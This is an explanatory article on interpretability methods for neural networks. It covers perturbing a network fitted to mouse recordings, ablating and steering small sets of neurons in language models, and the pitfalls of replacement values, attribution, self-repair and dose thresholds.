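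The team first identified three directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, that best distinguished the tones, the upcoming choices and the licks. To reproduce the recordings well, the network needed another seven to nine directions, which the team calls *residual dimensions*. These were only weakly related to which side the mouse would choose.

They then compared the neurons most closely aligned with the choice direction with those most closely aligned with an influential residual dimension. They perturbed the top 1 to 30 neurons in each ranking for the first tenth of a second of the delay, dividing the same total input among them however many there were.

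Perturbing 20 to 30 of the residual neurons, less than 1% of the network, reversed the decision. Perturbing the choice-selective neurons only weakened the difference between left and right, which recovered when the input stopped. The choice-selective neurons fired faster on average (14 spikes per second compared with 4), and their rates differed far more between left and right trials (by 15 spikes per second compared with 0.3).

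*Transient amplification* explains how the less informative neurons could have the larger effect. In a simple example, x is activity along a residual dimension and y is activity along the choice direction. At each step, x falls by half. The value of y also falls by half, but then gains three times the previous value of x. Nothing flows back from y to x. The table shows what happens after a push of the same size to either one:

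| Step | x after pushing x | y after pushing x | y after pushing y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 2.25 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 1.5 | 0.06 |

Pushing x changes y three times as much as pushing y directly, although both effects eventually fade. In the fitted network, the effect on the decision can last because activity settles into one of two stable states, one for each choice. If a shift of 2 in y is enough to move the network from one state to the other, pushing x reverses the decision and pushing y does not.

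The comparison was uneven because Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues had already tested the residual dimensions and used an influential one to choose the neurons. They were therefore comparing the choice direction with one of the most effective alternatives. Most neurons that don't encode the choice may have no special influence. As a control, they pushed the network in random directions outside both the coding and residual dimensions, and the decision did not change. The network also became more sensitive to pushes along the choice direction later in the delay.

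Bounds and Adesnik likewise found that the neurons most sensitive to a visual stimulus had no special influence on whether mice detected it. A simple sum of activity could explain their result, but the fitted network depends on specific connections that amplify only some patterns.

### Driving units and removing them

Lesions and stimulation don't always have opposite effects, even in a simple network. *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks trained on multisensory decision making* (Wierda, Dora and colleagues, 2025) trained 200 networks of 150 units each to judge whether flashes, clicks or both came at a high or low rate. It then grouped the units by how they responded and fed a constant extra input to one group at a time.

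| Units driven | Speed of decisions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice-selective | Faster | Higher |
| Selective for sight or sound | Faster | Lower |
| Selective for both choice and sense | Faster | Lower |
| Nearly silent | No clear change | Lower |
| All inhibitory units | Slower | Higher |

The groups differed in size, so it is hard to compare how strong their effects were. But size alone can't easily explain why driving some groups made the networks more accurate and driving others made them less accurate.

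Removing the choice-selective units made decisions faster, as driving them had. Wierda and colleagues suggest that these units normally help a network gather evidence for longer. Without them the network reaches a decision early, while overdriving them pushes its output to the decision threshold sooner. An experimenter who saw only the lesion result might wrongly predict that stimulation would slow decisions down.

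Comparing networks without intervening would have been misleading too. The more accurate networks had fewer choice-selective units, yet driving those units improved accuracy. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that a single unit's activity need not reflect how much it contributes to the result.

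Driving the choice-selective units had a clear effect in Wierda's networks but little effect in the network fitted to mice. The networks differed, but the type of input may also matter. Wierda and colleagues drove a whole class of units throughout each trial, so their networks had no chance to recover. The network fitted to mice did recover, after input to at most 30 units for a tenth of a second.

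### What complete access does not settle

Fakhar and Hilgetag had their network play 8,192 games for each single lesion. An animal could not complete that many trials with one neuron silenced, and its brain might adapt during them. Researchers can also restore a trained network exactly after each lesion. Lindsay points out that because they can record and control every unit, they can't blame an unexplained result on an unrecorded brain area or a change in the animal's alertness.

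These advantages remove the uncertainty about what happened in the network, but not about whether a brain works the same way. A network can match an animal's recorded activity and still respond differently to a perturbation. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tests this by fitting networks to simulated circuits with known wiring. One type of fitted network predicted that inactivating one area would make every response correct, but in the original circuits, inactivation left the rate of correct responses unchanged or lowered it by 3 percentage points. Networks with more biological constraints made better predictions. The decision reversals in Pereira-Obilinovic's network are therefore a hypothesis about mice, although the team reports that laser experiments in the same brain area found a similar pattern.

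Complete access also doesn't show researchers when they have understood a result. Lindsay proposes that they test their explanation by using it to predict the outcome of a new intervention, then carrying out that intervention. Fakhar and Hilgetag's account of the frozen player would pass this test if, after the loop was cut, holding unit 0 at a low value restored normal play. Jonas and Kording's list of 186 transistors doesn't predict which of them a fourth game would need.

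## Does removing a small set of units from a trained network remove one behaviour?

Fakhar and Hilgetag could remove each of their network's 19 units in turn. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, which form more than 100 billion pairs, so nobody can test every small set. Researchers instead choose a set that seems likely to matter, using a method that takes less computation, then remove it and see what the model can no longer do. The result depends on how they chose the set, what values they put in its place and which other abilities they tested.

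### Choosing which units to remove

One way to choose which units to remove is to compare activations in two conditions, such as sentences and lists of made-up words, and pick the units whose activations differ most. Because this involves no intervention, it can pick units that vary with the behaviour but have no effect on it.

A second method uses gradients. The gradient of a score m with respect to an activation h is the rate at which m changes as h changes slightly. A program can calculate it for every unit in one backward pass through the network. Multiplying it by Δh, the difference in the unit's activation between two inputs, estimates how much the unit contributes to the difference in the score:

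attribution = Δh × ∂m/∂h

The estimate fails when a unit's effect levels off. Suppose m equals h as h rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If h is 3 on one input and 0 on the other, replacing the 3 with 0 would lower m by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so the estimate is zero. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient over several points between 0 and 3. With ten evenly spaced points, three have a gradient of 1 and the rest have a gradient of 0, so the average is 0.3 and the estimate is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

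Arora and colleagues get better results with RelP, a method that replaces each nonlinear step with multiplication by a constant, chosen to give the same output on that input. In the example, the constant is 1/3, so a single backward pass gives the right answer of 1.

The most direct method is to intervene on one unit at a time, but this requires a separate run for each unit. It also misses units that back each other up, because removing either one alone changes nothing. Integrated gradients has the same weakness when it varies one unit at a time. RelP can divide the credit between such units. If m depends on the sum of two units' activations and levels off at 1, and both activations are 1, the proportional line has a slope of 1/2 and each unit gets half the credit. This may partly explain why RelP finds better sets.

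### Zero, average or borrowed values

To ablate a unit, researchers have to give it some other value. They usually choose zero, the unit's average, or its value on a different input. For example, suppose a unit's activation is 6 after a singular subject and 4 after a plural one, and later layers turn it into 2h − 10 points in favour of "is" over "are". On a singular sentence, the choice of value has a large effect:

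| Value given to the unit | Activation | Points for "is" over "are" |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (unit left alone) | 6 | +2 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |
| Average | 5 | 0 |
| Value from a plural sentence | 4 | −2 |

Setting the unit to zero makes it look vital, although it normally contributes only 2 points, because later layers are adapted to a value around 5. Replacing its value with the average removes the information about singular and plural and leaves the rest intact. But a unit may never take its average value, for example if it is always either 0 or 10. Holding thousands of units at their averages also creates a combination that no real input would produce.

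*Resample ablation* replaces a unit's value with its value on another input, so no single unit gets an impossible value. However, the new value carries information from the other input. In the example, this information pushes the model towards "are", so the score changes by twice the unit's contribution.

The average also depends on which texts the researchers use. If they average over sentences about parents and managers, the result preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. Averaging over all kinds of text removes this shared information too, so more units may appear to matter.

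Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that holding units of image classifiers at their average did more damage than holding them at zero. Units in those networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so the later layers had probably often received zeros during training. An ablation result is therefore more convincing if it holds with more than one replacement value.

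### Keeping the set and removing it

Researchers who have found a candidate set can test it in two ways. They can keep the set and ablate everything else of the same kind, or ablate the set and keep everything else. Arora and colleagues turn the results into two scores:

faithfulness = (m_keep − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_remove − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer. The score is m_full for the intact model, m_none with every candidate unit ablated, m_keep with only the set kept, and m_remove with only the set removed. If these scores are 5, 1, 4.6 and 1.4, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0.

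Faithfulness tests whether the set is sufficient, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. If units A and B back each other up, A alone has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because B takes over when A is removed. The pair has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A low completeness score therefore shows that the set as a whole is necessary, not that each unit in it is.

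The set of all units passes both tests, so a result is informative only if the set is small. Neither score measures what else the model loses. A set whose removal destroyed every ability would have an excellent completeness score for every behaviour.

### Two hundred neurons for agreement

Arora and colleagues applied both tests to subject–verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, using four sentence templates. Some templates put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model must choose between "have" and "has". For each template, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, then tested those neurons on 40 new pairs.

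Sets of about 200 neurons, or 0.04% of the model's feed-forward neurons, had nearly perfect scores on both tests. The number of distinct neurons may be even smaller, because Arora and colleagues count the same neuron separately at each word position. So removing a small set does remove this behaviour, at least on these templates. The attention blocks kept working throughout, though, and the 200 neurons are sufficient only alongside them, because something has to carry information about the subject to the place where the model chooses the verb.

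Many researchers had expected to need much larger sets of neurons, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They had turned to *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at once. Each entry, or feature, is a direction that can involve many neurons. Arora and colleagues found that sets of neurons could work as well as equally small sets of features. Features also reproduce the original activations imperfectly, leaving an error that nobody can interpret.

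Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than features partly because they examined the output of the feed-forward block, where each number is a weighted sum over all 14,336 neurons in the layer. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons' own activations instead and needed about a hundredth as many units. Switching the attribution method from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap between neurons and features.

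A second experiment suggests that small groups of neurons can carry out separate steps of a task. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores when the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions made sense and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the two neurons in the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

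Changing the six neurons in the "state" group, however, did not alter the model's top answer. Those neurons may reflect the reasoning without being necessary for it, or other neurons may have compensated for the change. This experiment is also weaker evidence of necessity than the agreement tests, because Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activations by a factor chosen from the range −4 to 4. A negative factor reverses a neuron's effect, which is a stronger change than removing it.

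### Networks trained to have small circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models that would be easier to analyse. They started with ordinary transformers and gradually forced most of the weights to zero during training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The models learned from Python code, and the team tested them on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark.

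To find the circuit for a task, the team gave each node an on-off switch and trained the switches to keep performance high with as few nodes as possible. A node could be a neuron, a channel in an attention block, or a point where a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. Switched-off nodes stayed at their average activation over the training text. The team usually kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

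These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

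Leo Gao and colleagues chose the circuits by a test of sufficiency, training the switches to give good performance with everything else off. When they then ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed. This second test matters because a circuit with backups elsewhere in the network would have passed the first test, but ablating it would not have made performance collapse.

But the two tests may agree because of how the models were trained. A model with so few connections can't spare neurons beyond those a task needs, so it has little room for backups. An ordinary model doesn't have this limit, and the 16-fold difference suggests that its circuits are considerably more spread out. The sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Leo Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable systems.

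One weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so removing the circuit for one task could damage another. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) presents weight-sparse training as a way to address this problem. It reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, a much larger share than in an ordinary model.

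### Selective units and particular classes

The dispute over whether single units matter is older than today's language models. Morcos and colleagues measured how strongly units in image classifiers preferred one class of image, using an index that neuroscientists apply to neurons:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was the entire output of one filter, which is applied across the whole image, so it contained many numbers.

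Selective units were not especially important to the performance of two trained image classifiers. In a small network that read handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage done by removing it (0.095). In a larger network that classified small photographs, the correlation was negative (−0.428), so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. Networks that had memorised random labels depended more on individual units than networks that had learned real patterns.

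Zhou and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that removing one unit hardly changes a network's overall accuracy, but found that it can badly damage accuracy on a few classes. If a network recognises 1,000 classes and removing a unit lowers its accuracy on five of them by 50 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units in its own network mattered for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

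An overall score can hide damage limited to one behaviour, which is what would show that a unit serves that behaviour. But a test of that behaviour alone can't show whether everything else has failed too.

### Units that respond to language

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences. Each unit was a single number in the residual stream after a layer, not a feed-forward neuron, and Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 such units.

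Researchers set the top units to zero in ten models and tested the models' command of language. Removing 0.125% of units, about 164 in Llama, caused a large drop in performance, with an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random sets of the same size. With 1% removed, Mistral-7B could no longer finish "The quick brown fox" and mostly repeated "fool", but it completed the sentence normally when random units were removed instead.

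The random sets control well for size but were not matched for activity. Zeroing a unit with a large value changes the network more than zeroing one already near zero. Each value in the residual stream is also a sum of what every earlier layer wrote there, and zeroing it erases all of those contributions. The 164 units can therefore represent the work of many more neurons.

Removing these units impaired judgments of grammar and sentiment much more than performance on two tests of inference. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that without them a model can't understand its input, and so can't do any task set in words. People with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but the language models receive problems only in words, so in practice they need these units for nearly everything.

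The same method gave mixed results for narrower abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units involved in hard arithmetic and in understanding that someone else holds a false belief. Removing the arithmetic units had the expected selective effect in only three models, and removing the false-belief units had it in only four.

A follow-up from an overlapping team, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), had more negative results. The team tested 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters, comparing the effects of removing the most responsive 1% of units, the least responsive 1% and 15 random sets. Removing the most responsive units did no more damage than removing the comparison sets, and on a set of mathematics problems, removing the least responsive units did the most damage. Values in the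 residual stream can be negative, so if the "least responsive" units included some with strongly negative values, this control may have removed much information.

Jamaa and colleagues also removed the arithmetic units and found that this hurt the models' performance on false-belief tests more than removing the units chosen for false beliefs did. If two abilities depend on separate sets of units, removing each set should mainly damage its own ability, a pattern that neuroscientists call a *double dissociation*. The result here was close to the reverse, a problem that a comparison with random units alone can't reveal.

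*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that ablating the neurons selected for verbs in Llama-3 changed the part of speech 46.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random neurons. For adverbs, the rates were 37% and 0.85%. The selected neurons matter more than random ones, but showing that the verb neurons serve verbs in particular would also require checking that removing them leaves nouns unaffected.

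### Neurons linked to false answers

A *hallucination* is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict hallucinations in six language models. They asked each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They calculated the size of each neuron's contribution to the residual stream relative to the output of its whole layer. They then trained a classifier to predict false answers from these values, with a penalty that pushed the classifier's weights for most neurons to zero.

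The surviving sets were tiny. In Llama-3.1-8B, about nine neurons remained, or 0.02 per thousand. A classifier using them was right on 70.1% of trivia answers, compared with 56.1% for one using the same number of random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, it was right only 43.1% of the time, worse than random neurons or chance. For the other five models, classifiers using the surviving sets did better than those using random sets on every test.

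These results concern encoding. To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Cheng Gao and colleagues scaled their activations down or up. Models with suppressed neurons were generally less willing to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give in when a user doubted their answer, or obey harmful instructions. This change is broader than the removal of hallucinations, and the team interprets it as a reduced tendency to comply. The team chose the size of each set of neurons partly by how well the model answered trivia questions with that set suppressed, so good performance on those questions afterwards is not independent evidence that the model was otherwise unharmed.

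Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters and compared suppression with random neurons from the same layers. They removed nine neurons from Gemma and seven from MedGemma, a medical version of it, and asked 500 questions in each of five runs:

| Neurons set to zero | Gemma, general trivia | MedGemma, biomedical questions |
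|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.6% correct | 48.6% correct |
| Selected | 47.2% | 47.7% |
| Random, same layers | 48.2% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that suppressing the selected neurons has a significant effect beyond that of suppressing random ones, but their significance test compared it only with no suppression. Gemma lost 2.4 points when the selected neurons were suppressed and 1.4 points when random neurons were suppressed, a difference of one point.

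The direction of the effect is also odd, since removing neurons that cause false answers should make a model more accurate. Scoring may partly explain this, because Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so a model that guessed less would have lost points. They also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight in the classifier, whereas Cheng Gao's group kept only those whose activity predicted false answers. Some of the nine neurons may therefore have been helping the model answer correctly.

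The main contribution of Cavus and colleagues is to show how arbitrary such a set can be. Suppose two neurons always have the same activity, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. This kind of classifier has a penalty equal to the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 1 however the weight is split between the two neurons, so a tiny difference in the data can lead the classifier to keep one and drop the other. A penalty on squared weights would be 1 for a single neuron but only 0.5 for an even split, so the classifier would keep both.

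Cavus and colleagues selected 22 neurons in Gemma across three sets of questions, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When they switched to the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the selected neurons stayed near the top of the ranking. They infer that the selected neurons are not uniquely necessary. This is plausible, but correlated neurons can have different effects on the output. The direct test would be to remove the selected neurons together with those highly correlated with them and see whether the effect grows. Cavus and colleagues leave this to future work.

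### One weight that ruins everything

The most extreme claim about necessity concerns a single weight, the strength of one connection, rather than a unit. Yu and colleagues reported that some language models have "super weights", and that setting just one to zero ruins everything the model writes. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that these weights are critical in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

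Yu's method finds super weights, which are not simply the largest weights, by looking for unusually large activations. Setting the largest weights to zero in two models had no effect on any of three measures of performance, but this doesn't show that those models lack super weights.

A super weight is necessary for behaviours as different as grammatical agreement, arithmetic and writing a poem. It would score very highly on completeness for any of them, and removing a random weight would not have nearly as large an effect. Only a test of unrelated abilities can show that the super weight is not specific to the behaviour under study.

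### When later layers make up the loss

Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, a later layer changed its output and made up for some of the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. The later layer is responding to a different input, and the model learns nothing new, unlike the finches that recovered their song over several days.

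Suppose part A adds 4 points to the right answer's score. A later part, B, adds nothing when A is present but adds 3 points when A is removed. Removing A alone lowers the score by only 1 point, and removing B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers it by 4. As with backup units, testing each part separately would understate their combined effect.

Some self-repair happens without a dedicated component. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each block, so when an ablation makes the stream smaller, rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the stream has two numbers, 3 and 4, and the first supports the right answer. The stream's length is 5, so rescaling turns the first number into 3/5 = 0.6. If an ablation reduces the 3 to 1, the length falls to 4.12 and the first number becomes 0.24 after rescaling. It would have been 0.20 if the scale had stayed the same, so rescaling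 makes up about a tenth of the loss.

Later work suggests that self-repair is common but unreliable. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found it in several families of models when they removed single attention heads. It usually restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Rescaling and small sets of neurons both contributed to it.

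It isn't obvious why models can self-repair. Training with *dropout*, which switches off random units, encourages it. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network can withstand dropout by copying information to several places. But McGrath and colleagues saw self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Researchers can measure self-repair by removing a part twice, once with later layers free to respond and once with those layers held at their original values. The difference between the two results is how much of the loss the later layers made up. Of the two circuit tests, only completeness leaves the neurons outside the set free to compensate, because faithfulness holds them at their averages. The 200 agreement neurons still scored well on completeness, which suggests that the other neurons could not repair much of the loss, or that the set already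 included those that would have.

### When ablation evidence is sound

Ablation is good evidence that a set of units is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails, removing equally active random units has much less effect, and the model can still do other tasks of similar difficulty. The result should also hold when the units' activations are replaced with a different value. If the behaviour persists, that is weaker evidence that the set is unnecessary, because backups or self-repair may be hiding its role. Researchers then have to remove the likely substitutes as well, or hold the later layers fixed, before drawing that conclusion.

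The evidence on agreement neurons comes closest to this standard, because Arora and colleagues tested both sufficiency and necessity on new sentences in an ordinary model. However, their two scores measure only agreement, and a model that had lost its grammatical ability in general could produce the same scores. We therefore know that removing about 200 neurons removes agreement, but not whether it also removes other behaviours.

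Correctly predicting how a model will handle unfamiliar input can further support an explanation of its behaviour, without removing any units. Leo Gao and colleagues found that one of their sparse models decides how to close a list by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. If so, a longer list should dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

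## Can a few units steer a trained network, or does steering need many?

Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, to cause behaviour that the prompt alone would not have produced. Researchers can do this by changing a few neurons or by adding a direction to the residual stream.

To find a direction, researchers usually run the model on texts with and without the behaviour and subtract one set of average activations from the other. Suppose a stream of three numbers averages (2, 5, 1) for polite replies and (1, 5, 3) for rude ones. The direction is then (1, 0, −2), and steering towards politeness with a strength of 0.5 adds (0.5, 0, −1) to the stream. Choosing a single strength therefore changes two of the three numbers. In a real model, it would change nearly all of the several thousand numbers in the stream at least slightly.

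### More features than units

A network might spread a feature over many units because it has more features to represent than units. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described this arrangement, called *superposition*, in 2022. Each feature gets its own direction instead of its own unit, and the directions overlap. Here is how two units could represent three features:

| Feature | Weight on unit 1 | Weight on unit 2 |
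|---|---:|---:|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can read a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the feature's weight for that unit, adding the results and treating negative totals as zero. If only A is present, the activations are 1 and 0. The total is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so only A registers. If A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and both features register at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

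Larger networks have room for many more directions. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine of about 1/64, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions. The stream can therefore hold far more than 4,096 directions that hardly interfere with one another.

Superposition makes single units imprecise for steering. In the example, raising unit 1 by 1 raises the reading for A by 1 but also lowers the readings for B and C by 0.5 each. To move the activations along B, an experimenter has to change both units. Superposition is one reason researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, but *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question how much neurons reveal about the structure behind a task.

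### Counting the units in a direction

The effective number of units in a direction v is

N_eff = (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_n²)² / (v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + v_n⁴)

If only one weight is nonzero, N_eff is 1. If n weights have the same size w and the rest are zero, the formula gives (nw²)² / (nw⁴) = n. N_eff doesn't depend on steering strength, because multiplying every weight by the same nonzero number leaves it unchanged. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions with weights drawn from a bell curve, N_eff is about 1,400.

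The formula is better known as the participation ratio. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses it to measure how many directions dominate a network's weights. According to *Differential Functionalism* (2026), its reciprocal is a standard measure in physics of whether a state extends over a whole system or sits on a few sites.

N_eff can make a direction look more concentrated than it is. If one weight is 10 and a hundred others are each 1, N_eff is only about 4, but the hundred small weights supply half of the direction's squared length. Removing them might greatly change the steering effect.

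The count also depends on which kind of unit is being counted. Driving one feed-forward neuron can change thousands of numbers in the residual stream. Reproducing a given direction in the stream might take only one neuron, if that neuron's output matches the direction, or it might take hundreds.

*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026) proposes measuring how much of an Arabic dialect's steering direction can be reproduced by rescaling the neurons selected for that dialect. As a chance baseline, a random 1% of the neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B (143 neurons) can reproduce only about 3.5% of the squared length of a typical direction in the 4,096-number residual stream. If the selected neurons can reproduce no more than that, rescaling them and adding the direction are largely different interventions.

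The claim that one direction controls a behaviour is about how simple the intervention is, not how few units it involves. Studies of refusal disagree on how many are involved. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) finds the effect spread redundantly over many dimensions, while *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) finds it in a small number.

### Turning a working neuron up or down

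Arora and colleagues steered a single neuron that their circuit-tracing method had picked out. It has the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group for the model's answer to the question about the state containing Dallas. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, on 50 questions of the same kind.

Within that range, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state on more than half of the questions, such as from "Austin" to "Texas" on the Dallas question. The neuron therefore affects one step, from the state to its capital, across many states.

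The small range makes this result more convincing, because the neuron never exceeded twice its own activation on that question and the later layers probably received values close to those they normally handle. Multiplying also has no effect on an inactive neuron, so this one must already have been active on the questions where steering worked. But the main experiment did not scale randomly chosen neurons in the same way. A comparison with equally active neurons from the same layer would show how unusual this one is.

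Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) did include random neurons in *From Heads to Neurons*, but they aimed to improve performance, not to switch behaviour. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two models that work with images and text. The tasks were answering questions about a picture, reading text in it, captioning it and finding its matching caption.

The researchers scored each neuron by how far its output pushed the model towards the right answer, and by how much of that push disappeared when they disrupted the attention heads that mattered most to the task. Switching off the highest-scoring 1% of neurons, about 3,500 in LLaVA, lowered performance by an average of 18%, compared with 1% for random neurons. Switching off the neurons with the highest average activity lowered it by 9%, so high activity alone doesn't explain the effect.

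For steering, Wang and colleagues drew neurons from this top 1%, favouring a group that several tasks shared. They learned a separate scaling factor for each neuron from 2,000 images and tested the result on 3,000 others. A penalty during learning kept the model's predictions close to the original ones. The table gives the average score over the four tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Neurons scaled | LLaVA | Qwen |
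|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Random, with learned factors | 57.2 | 62.5 |
| Selected, all with the same factor | 58.7 | 63.1 |
| Selected, with learned factors | 59.5 | 64.0 |

Wang and colleagues then tried the steered models on other datasets. With the factors unchanged, scores rose by only 0.2 to 0.7 points on each task. When they kept the same neurons but relearned the factors from a fifth of the new data, scores rose by an average of 1.6 points for LLaVA and 0.9 for Qwen. Steering random neurons did not raise scores, even with relearned factors.

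This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters, and that the choice carries over to new images better than the exact factors do, but the random sets had the same number of neurons and not necessarily the same activity. The gains are also small. These neurons adjust abilities the models already have, and the experiment gives no evidence that a handful of them could turn captioning on or off.

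### Dose, trigger and collapse

An experimenter can set a neuron's activation to any value instead of multiplying it. This can produce larger effects, but too large a value makes the model's text incoherent. In a June 2026 preprint, Liu, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, proposes a rule for when one neuron can change a behaviour before the text becomes incoherent.

Let r be the residual stream at the neuron's layer and v the list of weights along which the neuron writes. The experimenter adds t times v to the stream, where t is the *dose*. The *budget* B is the dose at which the added part becomes as long as the original stream:

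B = length of r / length of v

The dose in budgets is g = t/B. Liu found that v is usually almost perpendicular to r, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle and the new stream is its longest side. The stream's alignment with v, the cosine of the angle between them, is then

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

Alignment is the useful quantity because rescaling discards the stream's length. Without a dose, alignment is close to 0. As the dose grows, alignment approaches 1 and the stream's original content contributes less.

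The *trigger* is the alignment at which the behaviour changes. The *ceiling* is the alignment at which the text becomes repetitive or nonsensical. A neuron can control the behaviour only if its trigger is below its ceiling.

For example, suppose the stream has length 60 and the neuron's weights have length 2, so the budget is 30. With a trigger of 0.3, the behaviour changes at 0.314 budgets, a dose of about 9.4. If the text collapses at 1.5 budgets, a dose of 45, the ceiling is 1.5/√(1 + 1.5²) = 0.83. Any dose between 9.4 and 45 should then change the behaviour and leave the text readable. If the text instead collapses at 0.31 budgets, a dose of 9.3, the ceiling is 0.296, just below the trigger. No dose works in that case, because the text collapses before the behaviour changes.

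Liu drove 24 random neurons in each of six models. The five Qwen and Llama models collapsed at averages of 1.37 to 1.65 budgets, but Gemma-3-4B collapsed at an average of 0.31. One number in Gemma's residual stream is so large that it accounts for almost all of the stream's length, so the stream itself has a participation ratio of 1.1. An addition that is small compared with the total length can therefore swamp the other numbers, which carry most of the content. This explanation seems to apply only to extreme cases, because Phi-3.5-mini also has a low ratio, 5.4, but collapses at 1.38 budgets, much like the Qwen and Llama models.

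A second obstacle in Gemma is that it rescales the feed-forward block's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits the effect of forcing a neuron to a huge value. None of the neurons Liu tested raised the alignment above 0.19, however hard Liu drove them. Whether one unit can steer a model may therefore depend on a design choice unrelated to how the model encodes the behaviour.

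Liu concedes that the rule is close to a definition, since "control" here means that behaviour changes while the text stays coherent. The rule becomes a scientific claim only if researchers can predict the trigger and the ceiling before they steer.

### From English to Chinese and from adding to multiplying

The neuron that switches Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese has a trigger of 0.32 and a ceiling of 0.84. At a suitable dose, it switched the model to Chinese on all 12 test prompts, usually from the first token. It also did so when the prompt told the model to answer only in English.

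A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B makes the model multiply when it should add. Given "3+4=", the model writes that 3 × 4 = 12. Examples of addition in the prompt did not prevent the switch. The trigger is between 0.3 and 0.4, and the ceiling is again 0.84. The behaviour is easy to score because the answer either equals the product or doesn't. The model still multiplies correctly, so this neuron, like the one for language, seems only to select what the network does.

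The change to multiplication took eight tokens to appear, and larger doses did not speed it up. Unlike the language switch, it never appeared within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses. Checking only the next token would therefore have missed the neuron's effect.

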